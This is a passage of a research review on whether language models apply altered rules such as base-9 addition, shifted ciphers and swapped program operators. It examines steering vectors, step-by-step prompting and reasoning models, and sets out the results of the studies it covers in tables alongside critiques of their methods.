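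Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, studied a different kind of direction, the features found by a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that breaks the residual stream into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, the researchers took the 100 features that best distinguished written reasoning from other text. Between 45% and 90% of these became more active when they inserted a few associated words or phrases into text that contained no reasoning. The researchers then tested 248 of the remaining features with counterexamples written by another language model, and none met their criteria for tracking reasoning itself.

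A small additional experiment steered Gemma-3-12B with each of the top three features from one combination. The table gives accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, and on GPQA.

| Steering | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| Feature 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| Feature 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| Feature 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

Steering never raised accuracy. Two of the GPQA scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that steering damaged the model's answers in general. The researchers tried only one steering strength, twice each feature's maximum activation. They caution that steering results do not reliably show what a feature encodes.

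This shows that a direction can distinguish reasoning from other text without improving reasoning when it is added to the stream. Ma and colleagues give the example of a feature that responds to the word "wait". Amplifying it might make the model write "wait" more often without making it check its work. The result is consistent with the gains Hong and colleagues found, because they used a difference of means and tuned its strength.

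### Choosing between the prompt and memory

A vector that makes a model rely more on its prompt would be more directly useful for getting it to apply altered rules. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for such a vector, using mainly single false facts. Each prompt contained a statement such as "The capital of France is London", a question about it, and an instruction either to ignore the statement or to rely only on it. The model got credit for this example only if it answered "Paris" when told to ignore the statement and "London" when told to rely on it.

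The researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on this task. They then trained a direction in the layer 16 residual stream so that the answer would switch when they copied the component along that direction from a run with one instruction into a run with the other. To test the direction, they removed the instruction and set the component to 6 to get the stated answer or −6 to get the remembered one.

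This gave the right pair of answers 83% of the time, compared with 95% when the prompt included the written instruction. In the instruct model without fine-tuning, the same direction scored 73%, well above that model's score with the written instruction. In the base model it scored 0% without worked examples, but with ten examples in the prompt it did better than the written instruction. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B.

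There is good evidence that the direction carries the choice of source and not the answer itself. The same setting, 6, leads to "London" if the prompt names London and to "Rome" if it names Rome. The order of the layers also supports this, because swapping the attention outputs in layers 12 to 16 between runs was enough to switch the answer, but the stated answer did not become probable until after layer 24. Versions of the model that did better on the task also separated the two instructions more widely along this direction (correlation 0.91).

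This transfers to facts that were not in training, which a memorised variant could not do. But every test prompt contained a false statement, so the experiment does not show what happens when the model is set to favour the prompt over its memory and the prompt states nothing that conflicts with that memory. When the prompt does not state an altered rule, the model should return to the default rule.

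### Judging arguments by logic instead of belief

The argument "All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. Therefore, some dogs are cats." is valid because the conclusion follows from the premises, even though the conclusion is false. If the task is only to judge whether the conclusion follows, the model has to accept the stated premises and set aside what it has learned about animals. Among these experiments, this is the closest case to an altered rule, because a stated standard conflicts with what the model has learned and the model can't copy the answer from the prompt. It is not quite an altered rule, since the laws of logic are the usual ones.

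Models often judge valid arguments invalid because the conclusion is implausible, or invalid arguments valid because the conclusion is plausible. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) measure this *content effect* as a model's accuracy when validity and plausibility agree minus its accuracy when they conflict. Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy was about 99% when they agreed and 64% when they conflicted, so its content effect was 0.35.

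In the two main models tested, the internal direction for "valid" was similar to the direction for "true", with an average cosine similarity between 0.48 and 0.64. Directions for two unrelated distinctions had little similarity to the validity direction. Steering with the truth direction could also reverse judgments about validity.

To separate the two, the researchers subtracted the average stream on a true-or-false task from the average stream on the validity task. They added 1.5 times this vector to Qwen2.5-32B at layer 43. The content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072, but overall accuracy only rose from 81.6% to 82.2%. These figures show what happened to each kind of argument. Before steering, overall accuracy was the average of the accuracies for agreement and conflict. If it was calculated the same way afterward, then

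$$A_{\text{agree}} = \text{accuracy} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{content effect}, \qquad A_{\text{conflict}} = \text{accuracy} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{content effect}.$$

With steering, accuracy rose from 64% to about 79% when logic and belief conflicted, but fell from 99% to about 86% when they agreed. Steering mostly spread the errors more evenly between the two cases. Letting the model write out its reasoning gave a similar content effect (0.096) but higher accuracy (94.6%).

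Bertolazzi and colleagues report a much larger gain for Qwen3-14B, from 86.54% to 96.70%. But the second figure is the same as the model's accuracy with written reasoning, so it may be a mistake in the paper.

### Why one steering strength does not fit every model

Valentino, Kim and colleagues tested eight models on the same kind of task in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025). Their vector was the average stream before correct judgments minus the average before incorrect ones, so a positive α should help. They tried values of α between −3 and 3, and the table shows the results for the best value when the prompt had no worked examples.

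| Model | Best α | Accuracy (%) | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.9 | 58.2 → 73.6 | 44.0 → 6.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 77.8 | 17.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.9 | 78.3 → 85.1 | 30.8 → 14.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.8 | 73.3 → 74.1 | 32.4 → 20.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.6 | 85.0 → 83.3 | 8.5 → 1.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.3 | 75.7 → 77.8 | 14.4 → 12.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0 | 85.3 | 7.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −1.5 | 88.9 → 89.9 | 5.4 → 1.0 |

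No fixed steering strength α helped two of the models, and two others did best with a negative α. Adding four worked examples to the prompt changed the best α from −1.5 to 0.9 for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 1.8 to −0.3 for Gemma 2 2B. The researchers seem to have chosen these values on the test set, which would make the gains look larger than they are.

The criterion for "best" can also mislead, because it is the ratio of accuracy to content effect. With worked examples, the setting chosen for Llama 3.1 8B lowered accuracy from 40.6% to 30.7%, but it still counted as an improvement because the content effect fell by a slightly larger proportion.

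The signs of α make more sense if the vector mainly changes how readily a model answers "valid". A negative α generally raised accuracy on valid arguments, and a positive α generally raised it on invalid ones. Unlike Bertolazzi and colleagues' measure of the content effect, Valentino and colleagues' measure includes the difference in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments. A vector can therefore lower the measured content effect by correcting a model's preference for one answer, even if its answers depend no more on logic than before.

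For the two models that did not respond, the researchers chose the sign separately for each argument. Their method compares the model's internal state with its states on labelled training arguments. If most of the training arguments with the closest states are valid, it pushes the model toward "valid", and otherwise toward "invalid". This raised Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy from 77.8% to 92.6% but left Qwen 2.5 3B's at 85.3%.

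The result for Llama suggests that the model has information about validity that it doesn't fully use in its answers. But the labelled examples now determine which answer to favour, so a classifier makes part of the judgment instead of the model. Scoring the classifier's guesses by themselves could show how much. Testing forms of argument absent from the labelled examples would also help, since the classifier might be recognising familiar forms.

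Valentino and colleagues also tried the fixed vectors on two other reasoning benchmarks with three models. Of the six scores, two rose, three fell and one did not change. The largest drop was for Gemma 2 9B, from 62.2% to 52.2%. These results give little reason to expect that a vector built for one stated task will help with another, though Valentino and colleagues describe them as partial generalisation.

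### Can a vector supply the rule itself?

A vector can encode a mapping from inputs to outputs. Davidson and colleagues found that vectors could replace an instruction, and Ye and colleagues pushed a model towards adding one on an unrelated prompt by inserting attention-head outputs.

Suppose a researcher subtracts the average residual stream on base-10 sums from the average on base-8 sums, then adds the resulting vector to the stream while the model processes the prompt 25 + 16. If the prompt does not mention a base and the model answers 43, the vector has supplied base 8. If the prompt specifies base 9, the correct answer is 42. An answer of 43 would mean the vector has overridden the stated rule and is, in effect, a memorised variant stored outside the model's weights.

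A vector for rule following should instead come from many altered rules. The researcher could collect prompts with different bases and card values, then subtract the average residual stream before default answers from the average before correct ones. The parts specific to each rule should largely cancel. Minder and colleagues' training had a similar advantage because it covered many different false facts, so no single answer would work for all of them. The problems in the two groups of prompts would need to be equally hard, or the vector might just reflect their difficulty.

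Even a vector that made the model rely fully on its prompt would not do the calculation. One test by Minder and colleagues is similar to changing a card's value. The prompt states that 5 = 9 and asks for (5 + 1)/2, which changes the answer from 3 to (9 + 1)/2 = 5. Other prompts give the final answer directly, such as (5 + 1)/2 = 7. The researchers report that both steering and fine-tuning generally worked better when the model could copy the answer than when the prompt changed only one part of the calculation.

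## Does writing out the steps help a model apply an altered rule?

An altered rule often requires the model to calculate in a way it has rarely seen. Asking for written steps splits the calculation into smaller ones without adding anything to the rule. The model still has to use the altered rule in each step.

### One sum in base 9

Suppose the prompt states that all numbers are in base 9 and asks for 57 + 36. The answer is 104, while the base-10 sum is 93. A model that answers immediately has to get from the two numbers to 104 without writing anything in between. With written steps, it can work column by column:

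1. In the units column, 7 + 6 is thirteen, which is one nine and four more. Write 4 and carry 1.
2. In the second column, 5 + 3 + 1 is nine, which is one nine and nothing more. Write 0 and carry 1.
3. The answer is 104.

Writing out the steps lets a model work on one pair of digits at a time. Base 9 has only 81 pairs of digits, compared with 5,184 pairs of two-digit numerals, so the model could much more plausibly have learned the result of each step. Each written line can also restate the rule just before the model applies it.

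However, each column gives the default rule another chance to return. In most text "7 + 6 =" comes before 13, and a model that writes 13 may put down the 3 and carry the 1. The final answer shows where this happened:

| Column where the model uses base 10 | Answer |
|---|---|
| Neither | 104 |
| Units only | 103 |
| Second only | 94 |
| Both | 93 |

Counting only 93 as a return to the default would miss two of the three errors. Mistakes also accumulate across columns, so if a model gets each column right 80% of the time, independently of the other, it gets only 64% of two-column sums right.

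Another method deliberately does the addition in base 10. The model converts 57 and 36 from base 9 to 52 and 33, adds them to get 85, and converts 85 back to 104. Sample responses in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, a paper on models trained to reason, use this method to add 66 and 50 in base 7, computing 48 + 35 = 83 in base 10. A model that skips the last conversion gives a correct sum in the wrong base. For this reason, *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) counts 11 as a wrong answer to 5 + 6 in base 7, where the sum is 14.

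### Accuracy with and without steps in 2023

Wu and colleagues ran most of their tasks twice, once with a plain question and once with the phrase "Let's think step by step" added. They stated all the altered rules in words. The table shows the percent accuracy of the March 2023 version of GPT-4, first without the added phrase and then with it. The gap is the score under the default rule minus the score under the altered rule.

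| Task (default / altered) | Default | Altered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition (base 10 / base 9) | 100.0 → 98.2 | 23.4 → 38.6 | 76.6 → 59.6 |
| Addition (base 10 / base 8) | 100.0 → 98.2 | 82.3 → 60.2 | 17.7 → 38.0 |
| SET card game (usual / changed number rule) | 100.0 → 100.0 | 21.0 → 61.0 | 79.0 → 39.0 |
| Notes of melodies (C major / other keys) | 48.2 → 64.3 | 20.4 → 44.9 | 27.8 → 19.4 |
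| Logic (true / false premises) | 93.8 → 98.8 | 74.1 → 82.7 | 19.7 → 16.1 |
| Running programs (lists start at 0 / 1) | 58.4 → 73.5 | 18.6 → 24.8 | 39.8 → 48.7 |
| Chess openings (usual / knights and bishops swapped) | 73.8 → 87.8 | 50.0 → 53.6 | 23.8 → 34.2 |
| Positions in a room (usual / shuffled directions) | 79.0 → 98.0 | 34.0 → 13.0 | 45.0 → 85.0 |
| Ukulele chords (usual / one string retuned from G to A) | 39.8 → 20.4 | 1.9 → 16.7 | 37.9 → 3.7 |

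With steps, the score under the altered rule rose in seven of these nine comparisons, but the gap between the default and altered scores narrowed in only five. For programs and chess, steps helped with the altered rule but helped more with the default one. For the retuned ukulele, the gap almost disappeared, but over half of that change came from worse answers under the usual tuning. The altered score therefore shows better than the gap whether steps help a model apply the altered rule.

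The largest gain, 40 points, was in the card game SET, where players look for three cards that match or differ in certain ways. Normally the numbers on the three cards must be all the same or all different, but the altered rule requires exactly two to be the same. The comprehension check asked whether three given cards formed a valid set, and writing out the steps raised GPT-4's score on it from 74% to 96%. Some of the 40-point gain may therefore come from understanding the rule better, not only from searching more carefully.

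The comprehension check for base 9 asked models to name the next number. GPT-4 scored 90%. A model that ignored the base would score 50%, since only half of the numbers require a carry. Claude and PaLM-2 scored 48% and 54%, so there is little sign that they understood the base, and their accuracy on base-9 sums stayed below 3% whether or not they wrote out the steps. GPT-4's errors on the sums are harder to attribute to misunderstanding, because if it had handled each column as reliably as the check, it would have solved about 81% of them, about twice its actual score.

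For chess, the model had to judge whether a four-move opening was legal. GPT-4 always named the right starting squares for the swapped pieces, yet its accuracy was close to chance. Every opening in the test was legal in one version of chess and illegal in the other, so a model that kept the usual rules would have been wrong on almost every altered question. GPT-4 was therefore not simply using the usual rules.

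The shuffled directions give the clearest case of a model stating a rule and then failing to use it. The prompt redefined the coordinates of north, south, east and west, and asked GPT-4 to list the four directions and the positions of three objects in one response. When it wrote out the steps, it listed the directions correctly in all 100 rooms but placed all three objects correctly in only 13, slightly below the 17 expected from guessing. Writing out the steps also lowered its accuracy in three of the five other altered direction systems. These scores don't measure how many of the wrong positions fit the usual directions.

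GPT-4 made more errors on longer sums. When it wrote out the steps, its accuracy in base 9 fell from 39% for two-digit numbers to 15% for four-digit numbers, while in base 10 it fell from 98% to 83%. The base-9 figures are consistent with a constant accuracy of about 62% per column. In base 11, accuracy fell from 57% to 9%, much more than a constant error rate per column would predict.

Some models did worse even on short sums when asked to write out the steps. Claude's accuracy fell from 22% to 1% in base 8, and PaLM-2's from 99% to 82% in base 10. Wu and colleagues suggest that asking for steps may make an easy problem seem difficult, or that a model may have memorised answers without learning how to derive them. The second explanation would also fit GPT-4's 22-point drop in base 8, since that base is common in training text.

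### Showing the model how to write the steps

GPT-4 could add in base 8 by writing out the steps when the prompt showed how to lay them out. Wu and colleagues included worked sums in the prompt, each in the same base as the question. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on two-digit sums, in percent.

| Worked examples | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base 8 | 60.2 | 97.3 | 99.1 | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
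| Base 9 | 38.6 | 48.1 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 85.8 | 88.4 |
| Base 11 | 56.5 | 25.7 | 44.0 | 68.4 | 79.6 | 86.9 |

One example was enough in base 8, so the model was much more capable than it had appeared when prompted with "Let's think step by step". Performance in base 9 improved more slowly and levelled off about 11 points below base 10. In base 11, the first example lowered performance, perhaps because that base needs a letter as an extra digit.

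These gains are harder to interpret than those from the bare phrase, because a worked sum can supply the mapping for base 9 and the phrase cannot. The printed base-11 example includes the line "In base-11, 5+8=12", and sixteen examples contain up to 32 such facts, which the model could copy when the same digits come up again. A stricter test would show worked sums in base 8 and then ask for 57 + 36 in base 9. In the units column, a model that follows the stated base should write 7 + 6 = 14, while a model that copies the examples would write 15.

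### Shift ciphers and the three influences on written steps

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, asked GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B to decode seven-letter strings written in shift ciphers, which work like the Caesar cipher described earlier. They tested every forward shift from 1 to 25, and the prompt stated the shift and gave one decoded example. The closest thing to a default rule here is a shift of 13, by far the most common shift online, where people use it to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions.

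Without steps, GPT-4 scored zero for most of the shifts. When the example showed the decoding letter by letter, its average rose to 32%. It was nearly perfect on an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters and included the formula, so it could do the arithmetic. Adding the formula to the letter version also helped, but less.

Prabhakar and colleagues found three separate influences on the scores, the first being the amount of work in each step. The model can count backward or forward, so a shift of $k$ takes $\min(k, 26-k)$ moves per letter. Accuracy fell as the shift rose from 1 to 12, then recovered toward 25. The model sometimes mixed up the two directions. For example, it can undo a shift of 20 by going back 20 places or forward 6, but it sometimes went back 6.

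Memorisation also affects accuracy, which jumped at a shift of 13 even though that shift needs the most moves. The third influence is how probable the answer is as text. At a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 70% of common words such as "mariner" but 26% of nonsense strings such as "xcbrouw". In a regression on GPT-4's answers, each influence had a significant effect after controlling for the others.

The researchers also compared the letters in GPT-4's steps with its final answers. Each row of the table covers 100 strings.

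| Shift and type of answer | Steps correct | Final answer correct | Final answer correct after wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, common word | 26 | 53 | 34 |
| 4, nonsense | 21 | 8 | 1 |
| 13, common word | 16 | 70 | 55 |
| 13, nonsense | 16 | 26 | 19 |

For common words at a shift of 13, most of the correct answers came after incorrect steps. GPT-4 may have guessed the word from steps that were nearly right. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that it may also have decoded the text directly, without using the steps, which it could do only for the shift it had memorised. Either way, a correct answer after written steps doesn't prove that the steps produced it.

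The opposite error, in which correct steps lead to a wrong answer, is more worrying for altered rules. At a shift of 4, GPT-4 wrote the correct letters in its steps for 21 nonsense strings but gave the wrong final answer for 14 of them. Under an altered rule, the default answer is often the more probable text, so a model could apply the rule correctly in each step and still finish with the default.

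Steps help only if the model writes down its intermediate results. When the researchers told GPT-4 to work through the letters but print an asterisk for each one, it did about as badly as with no steps, and many of its answers were words associated with codes, such as "encryption".

Another prompt described a shift of 13 but demonstrated a shift of 14. GPT-4 did about as well as with a correct example. It may have followed the stated rule over the demonstrated one, or it may have relied on the shift of 13 that it had memorised. Describing a shift of 4 and demonstrating 5 would distinguish between these explanations.

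### Evidence from later studies

No one seems to have fully repeated the 2023 comparison on models from 2025 or 2026. It is also harder to run now, because newer models often write out steps without being asked. Llama 3.1 already did this in the cipher study, in the condition meant to have no steps.

Some older tasks are now too easy to show whether writing out the steps helps. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and o1-mini, a model trained to reason, solved every problem in an experiment with different number bases. Part of *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) has a similar limit, because GPT-4o scored at least 90% with and without steps when the prompt reinforced what it had learned in training. Any benefit would have to appear when the prompt conflicts with that knowledge,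 which the paper treats as the harder case.

Ciphers remained difficult for longer. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) found that automatically generated task instructions helped most at uncommon shifts. The paper suggests this is because the instructions spelled out how to wrap around the end of the alphabet. At a shift of 10, however, Llama 3.1 405B improved with the instructions but GPT-4o got worse.

*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) prints two GPT-4o responses that closely resemble the earlier GPT-4 results. With a shift of 6, the model decoded a message correctly after writing out every letter. When it encoded a message without steps, its output shifted back to "goon deeds bring joty", presumably instead of "good deeds bring joy". With a shift of 3, it reasoned correctly about "udnler coptzh" but answered "ranker zlmqwe" instead of "rakibo zlmqwe", turning the first nonsense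 word into an English word. These are single examples, but the last error is the kind that the effect of probability predicts.

### Do steps help less when the answer is counter-intuitive?

*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 40 real policies whose effects economists and other social scientists have measured. The models had to say what would have happened to an outcome without the policy. In one counter-intuitive case, Israeli daycare centres began fining parents for late pickups and lateness increased.

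On questions that asked for a direction of change, asking for written steps raised accuracy by 26.7 percentage points for obvious results and 13.8 points for counter-intuitive ones. Without steps, accuracy was similar, at 70% on the counter-intuitive cases and about 73% on the rest. Steps removed a little under half of the errors on the counter-intuitive cases and roughly nine-tenths on the others. He concludes that the first step often starts from the intuitive answer and that later steps only partly correct it. Taking the majority answer from ten attempts hardly helped on the counter-intuitive cases, so most of these errors were consistent rather than random.

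The evidence is thin, however. Only eight of the directional cases were counter-intuitive, He alone classified the cases, and three annotators who predicted the results showed only fair agreement. The wording of the questions also allows another explanation. Since the fines increased lateness, the correct answer is that lateness would have decreased without them. A model that wrongly believes fines reduce lateness should answer "increase", but if it also overlooks "not" in the question, it answers "decrease" and is right by accident. In obvious cases, overlooking "not" leads to the wrong answer. If writing out the steps mainly helps models notice "not", it would help less in counter-intuitive cases even if intuition did not influence the reasoning.

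The study also has limited bearing on altered rules because its prompts never state one. The correct answers are published findings, so a model could get them right by remembering the research. With 57 + 36 in base 9, by contrast, the prompt gives the rule, and relying on memory leads to the wrong answer, 93.

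## Do models trained to reason apply altered rules more reliably?

Reasoning models write long chains of thought, which could help with an altered rule by giving the model more chances to apply it and to detect when it has reverted to the usual rule. But nearly all the problems used in reasoning training presumably follow the usual rules, so the training could also strengthen the model's tendency to solve familiar problems in the familiar way.

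Fine-tuning a model on a specific altered rule, such as face cards being worth 5, may improve its performance only because it memorises that variant. Memorisation is less likely to explain a gain from reasoning training, which isn't aimed at altered rules.

### Rare tasks in 2024

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, on five tasks that each have a common and a rare version. For example, the common version of a sorting task asks for words in alphabetical order, and the rare version asks for reverse alphabetical order. The rare versions don't redefine anything, so they test unfamiliar procedures rather than altered rules.

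Five older models did much better on the common version of at least some tasks than on the rare version, whereas o1 did about equally well on both. For example, o1 correctly formed acronyms from the first letters of words 100% of the time and from the second letters 99.9% of the time. A gap appeared when the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was clearly better at alphabetical order than at reverse order. It also decoded the common shift cipher better than a rare one, but only when the decoded message was improbable text.

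OpenAI did not show o1's chain of thought but reported its length. On the rare cipher and the second-letter acronyms, o1 wrote far more tokens than on the common versions, and its accuracy was almost the same. This fits the idea that extra steps can make up for unfamiliarity, although the length was almost the same across versions of the other three tasks.

### Familiar problems with a changed condition

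The main evidence that reasoning training can hurt comes from *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which altered well-known problems so that the usual solution no longer applies. The mathematical part started with 90 AIME problems and 130 of the hardest problems in MATH500, another set of competition questions. GPT-4o mini proposed five altered versions of each problem, and o4-mini solved and screened them. A human reviewer then checked the versions that passed, leaving 84 of the original 1,100.

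The other 80 items are trivial versions of only ten classic puzzles. In one, a car arrives at a partly full garage with infinitely many spaces, so the attendant can direct it to any empty space. Another includes a rumour that one of twelve coins is heavier, along with a statement that all twelve are identical.

Most of the changes are stated conditions rather than altered rules, because arithmetic and logic work as usual. One of the examples used to guide GPT-4o mini comes closer to an altered rule, because the solver must round each square root down before raising the sum to the sixth power.

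Jang and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary counterparts. They asked both to work step by step, so the comparison tests the effect of reasoning training or a built-in reasoning mode rather than the effect of writing out steps. The table gives percent accuracy for six pairs. Where only one model is named, the researchers tested it with its reasoning mode off and then on.

| Ordinary → reasoning | Altered AIME | Altered MATH500 | Altered puzzles |
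|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B → QwQ-32B | 45.8 → 42.5 | 40.9 → 34.8 | 30.2 → 38.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.4 → 29.6 | 47.1 → 30.6 | 67.7 → 37.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 42.7 → 20.8 | 53.5 → 23.3 | 64.5 → 38.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 45.6 → 39.7 | 47.0 → 38.0 | 54.0 → 50.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.2 → 46.1 | 49.8 → 48.0 | 65.9 → 65.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.7 → 46.7 | 36.0 → 32.0 | 73.3 → 52.8 |

The reasoning version did worse in 17 of the 18 comparisons. The largest drops were in the two Qwen3 models and, on the puzzles, in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most of the other differences on the mathematical problems are smaller than each score's reported uncertainty of about 5 to 8 points. All of these models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about later ones.

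The paper's preferred measure makes the case against reasoning training look stronger. It counts only responses that GPT-4o mini judges to have recognized the altered condition, based on a comparison of each response's first 15 paragraphs with the reference solution. GPT-4o mini is given only the beginning of a reasoning model's response, but an ordinary model's whole response may fit into 15 paragraphs. The judge then has the finished solution and is more likely to exclude the response if it is wrong.

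Which model does better can depend on the measure. On the puzzles, QwQ had higher raw accuracy, but the ordinary Qwen model scored slightly higher on the paper's measure (40.9% to 39.1%). Jang and colleagues also tested six reasoning models that other groups had built from Qwen2.5 models of various sizes. On the altered AIME problems, four of the six had higher raw accuracy than the ordinary model of the same size, but five scored lower on the paper's measure. Five other models, trained from Qwen2.5-7B with different RL methods, all had lower raw accuracy on AIME, while on MATH500 two did better and three did worse.

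### Faults in the answer keys

Some of the reference answers are wrong. The paper prints six of the altered mathematical problems, and three of them have faults:

- One asks for all real solutions of (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2. The key accepts x = 3 and x = −1, but x = −1 makes the denominator zero.
- One asks for the smallest positive value of (abc − def)/(ghi), where the letters stand for the digits 1 to 9 and the first six are consecutive numbers in some order. The key gives 1/36, but (1·5·6 − 2·3·4)/(7·8·9) is 1/84.
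- One asks for the least possible value of a + b when b can be any number greater than 1. No least value exists, because b can always be closer to 1.

If many of the unprinted problems have similar faults, a model would sometimes lose credit for checking its work. Exact-match scoring adds to the uncertainty, since some answers are long expressions with square roots that a model could write in several ways. o4-mini had solved the problems during construction, yet it later scored only 19% on the AIME part. These faults could explain part of the drop on the mathematical problems, but not the drop on the puzzles, which have simple answers and a separate scoring method.

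### How a response abandons the stated condition

In one puzzle, a pair of rabbits is permanently infertile, so the number of rabbits never changes. A reasoning model dismissed permanent infertility as too trivial, assumed the infertility was temporary, and so arrived at the familiar Fibonacci sequence. Jang and colleagues call this kind of failure *interpretation overload*, in which the model considers several readings of a plain condition and may switch between them.

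They call it *input distrust* when a model treats the condition as a typo or a translation error. One prompt included a statement that the problem was not the Tower of Hanoi, a well-known puzzle about moving disks between pegs. The model treated this statement as a mistake and solved the Tower of Hanoi. In *partial instruction attention*, the model uses only some of the instructions, typically the last or most prominent.

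To measure the return to the usual solution, the researchers split each response into $p$ paragraphs and turned each paragraph $r_i$ into a vector. They calculated the share of paragraphs that are closer to the solution of the original problem than to the solution of the altered one:

$$S = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\cos(r_i, r_{\text{orig}}) > \cos(r_i, r_{\text{mod}})\right].$$

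Accuracy hardly changed until this share reached about 40%, then fell sharply. In wrong answers from reasoning models, the share also rose as the response went on. This is consistent with the models gradually shifting to the old solution, but some of the rise is expected in any case, because a response that reaches a wrong answer will tend to look less like the correct solution by the end.

The puzzles give better evidence that models recognize a condition and then fail to apply it. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B seemed to recognize the condition in 96% of its responses, but only 37% of its answers were correct. The judge was lenient, though, because it counted the condition as recognized if any step was similar to one in the reference solution.

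Some of these failures may happen more because the model suspects a mistake in the problem than because it can't apply the altered rule. A person who sees "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem" above a description of the Tower of Hanoi might also suspect an error. Jang and colleagues added text saying that the problem contained no typos and that the model must follow the instructions as written. The three versions of this hint raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the altered AIME problems from 30% to between 36% and 43%. The best one brought it close to its accuracy with reasoning off.

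*Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering* (2026) also reports that adding a fixed instruction to the prompt of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, substantially improved its performance on the altered mathematical problems. The paper attributes the improvement to preventing an early misreading, but adds that a fixed instruction is not enough when the reasoning goes wrong later.

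### Does longer reasoning make the failure worse?

In a more direct test, Jang and colleagues limited the length of Qwen3-32B's reasoning. When the model reached the limit, they inserted a sentence that ended its reasoning and made it answer. The table shows accuracy in percent. The limits in the middle two rows were 6,000 and 10,000 tokens for AIME, and 4,000 and 6,000 for MATH500.

| Limit on reasoning | Altered AIME | Original AIME | Altered MATH500 | Original MATH500 |
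|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 51.5 | 28.7 | 42.0 | 68.0 |
| Medium | 39.7 | 50.0 | 36.0 | 76.5 |
| High | 36.0 | 57.4 | 34.0 | 81.0 |
| None | 29.6 | 72.8 | 30.6 | 85.5 |

Each increase in reasoning length improved results on the original problems and worsened them on the altered ones. The weights were the same throughout, so differences between models can't explain the pattern. Faulty answer keys might explain some of it, since a solution reached with less reasoning is more likely to repeat a careless mistake in the key.

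However, o4-mini scored higher on altered problems at medium and high reasoning effort, a setting users can choose, than at low effort. Going from low to medium to high changed its accuracy from 19% to 25% to 23% on the altered AIME problems, and from 27% to 38% to 39% on the altered MATH500 problems. Its scores in the main comparison match its low-effort scores on both sets. At medium or high effort, it does about as well on the altered MATH500 problems as the ordinary GPT-4o models, which scored 36% and 38%, but it remains behind them on AIME.

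The difference may arise because many of the alterations make a problem much shorter. A model that accepts the condition may need only a few steps, and anything it writes after that gives it another chance to return to the original problem. Jang and colleagues dispute this for the set as a whole, taking o4-mini's gains as evidence that most of their items require complex reasoning.

### Replacing the mathematical rule itself

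Chen and colleagues came closer to testing altered rules by using the stated false rules described earlier. Gemini 2.5 Pro invented these rules, rewrote ordinary problems to include them and solved the new versions. Normally, 12 = 2² × 3¹ has (2 + 1) × (1 + 1) = 6 divisors. In one altered problem, the rule is to add the two brackets instead, which gives 5. The model factorised 12 correctly but then multiplied as usual.

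The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 64.2% on ordinary problems and 36.0% on altered ones. The larger model had a similar drop, from 74.8% to 41.2%. The RL training for both models rewarded correct final answers on ordinary competition problems and gave them no practice with replaced rules.

Chen and colleagues report no scores on the altered set for the models before RL, so the drop does not show that RL caused the failures. On ordinary problems from the same benchmark, RL raised the larger model's accuracy from 68.8% to about 74%. RL also helped on the altered problems if the model would have solved, for example, 35% of them without it, but did harm if the model would have solved 50%. On the altered set, the two trained models kept almost the same share of their ordinary accuracy, 55% and 56%, so the larger one was not noticeably more prone to applying the usual rules.

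### Programs with swapped operators

Programs allow a stricter test because a language's formal definition leaves little room for interpretation. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the complete rules of a small C-like language, along with a program to run. In one altered version, familiar operators trade meanings, so + subtracts and < means "greater than". In another, symbols from a rare historical script replace the operators and keywords.

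The two versions help separate causes of failure. A model has to resist the familiar meanings of the swapped operators, but the rare symbols have none. A model that fails only on the swapped operators is probably applying their usual meanings, while one that fails on both may have trouble using formal rules at all.

The best of 11 frontier models from 2025 correctly predicted the final values of a program's variables up to 90% of the time under the usual rules. Accuracy fell by as much as 40 to 60 percentage points when the rules were altered and the programs were more complex. This drop combines the effects of both changes, and it does not compare reasoning models with ordinary ones.

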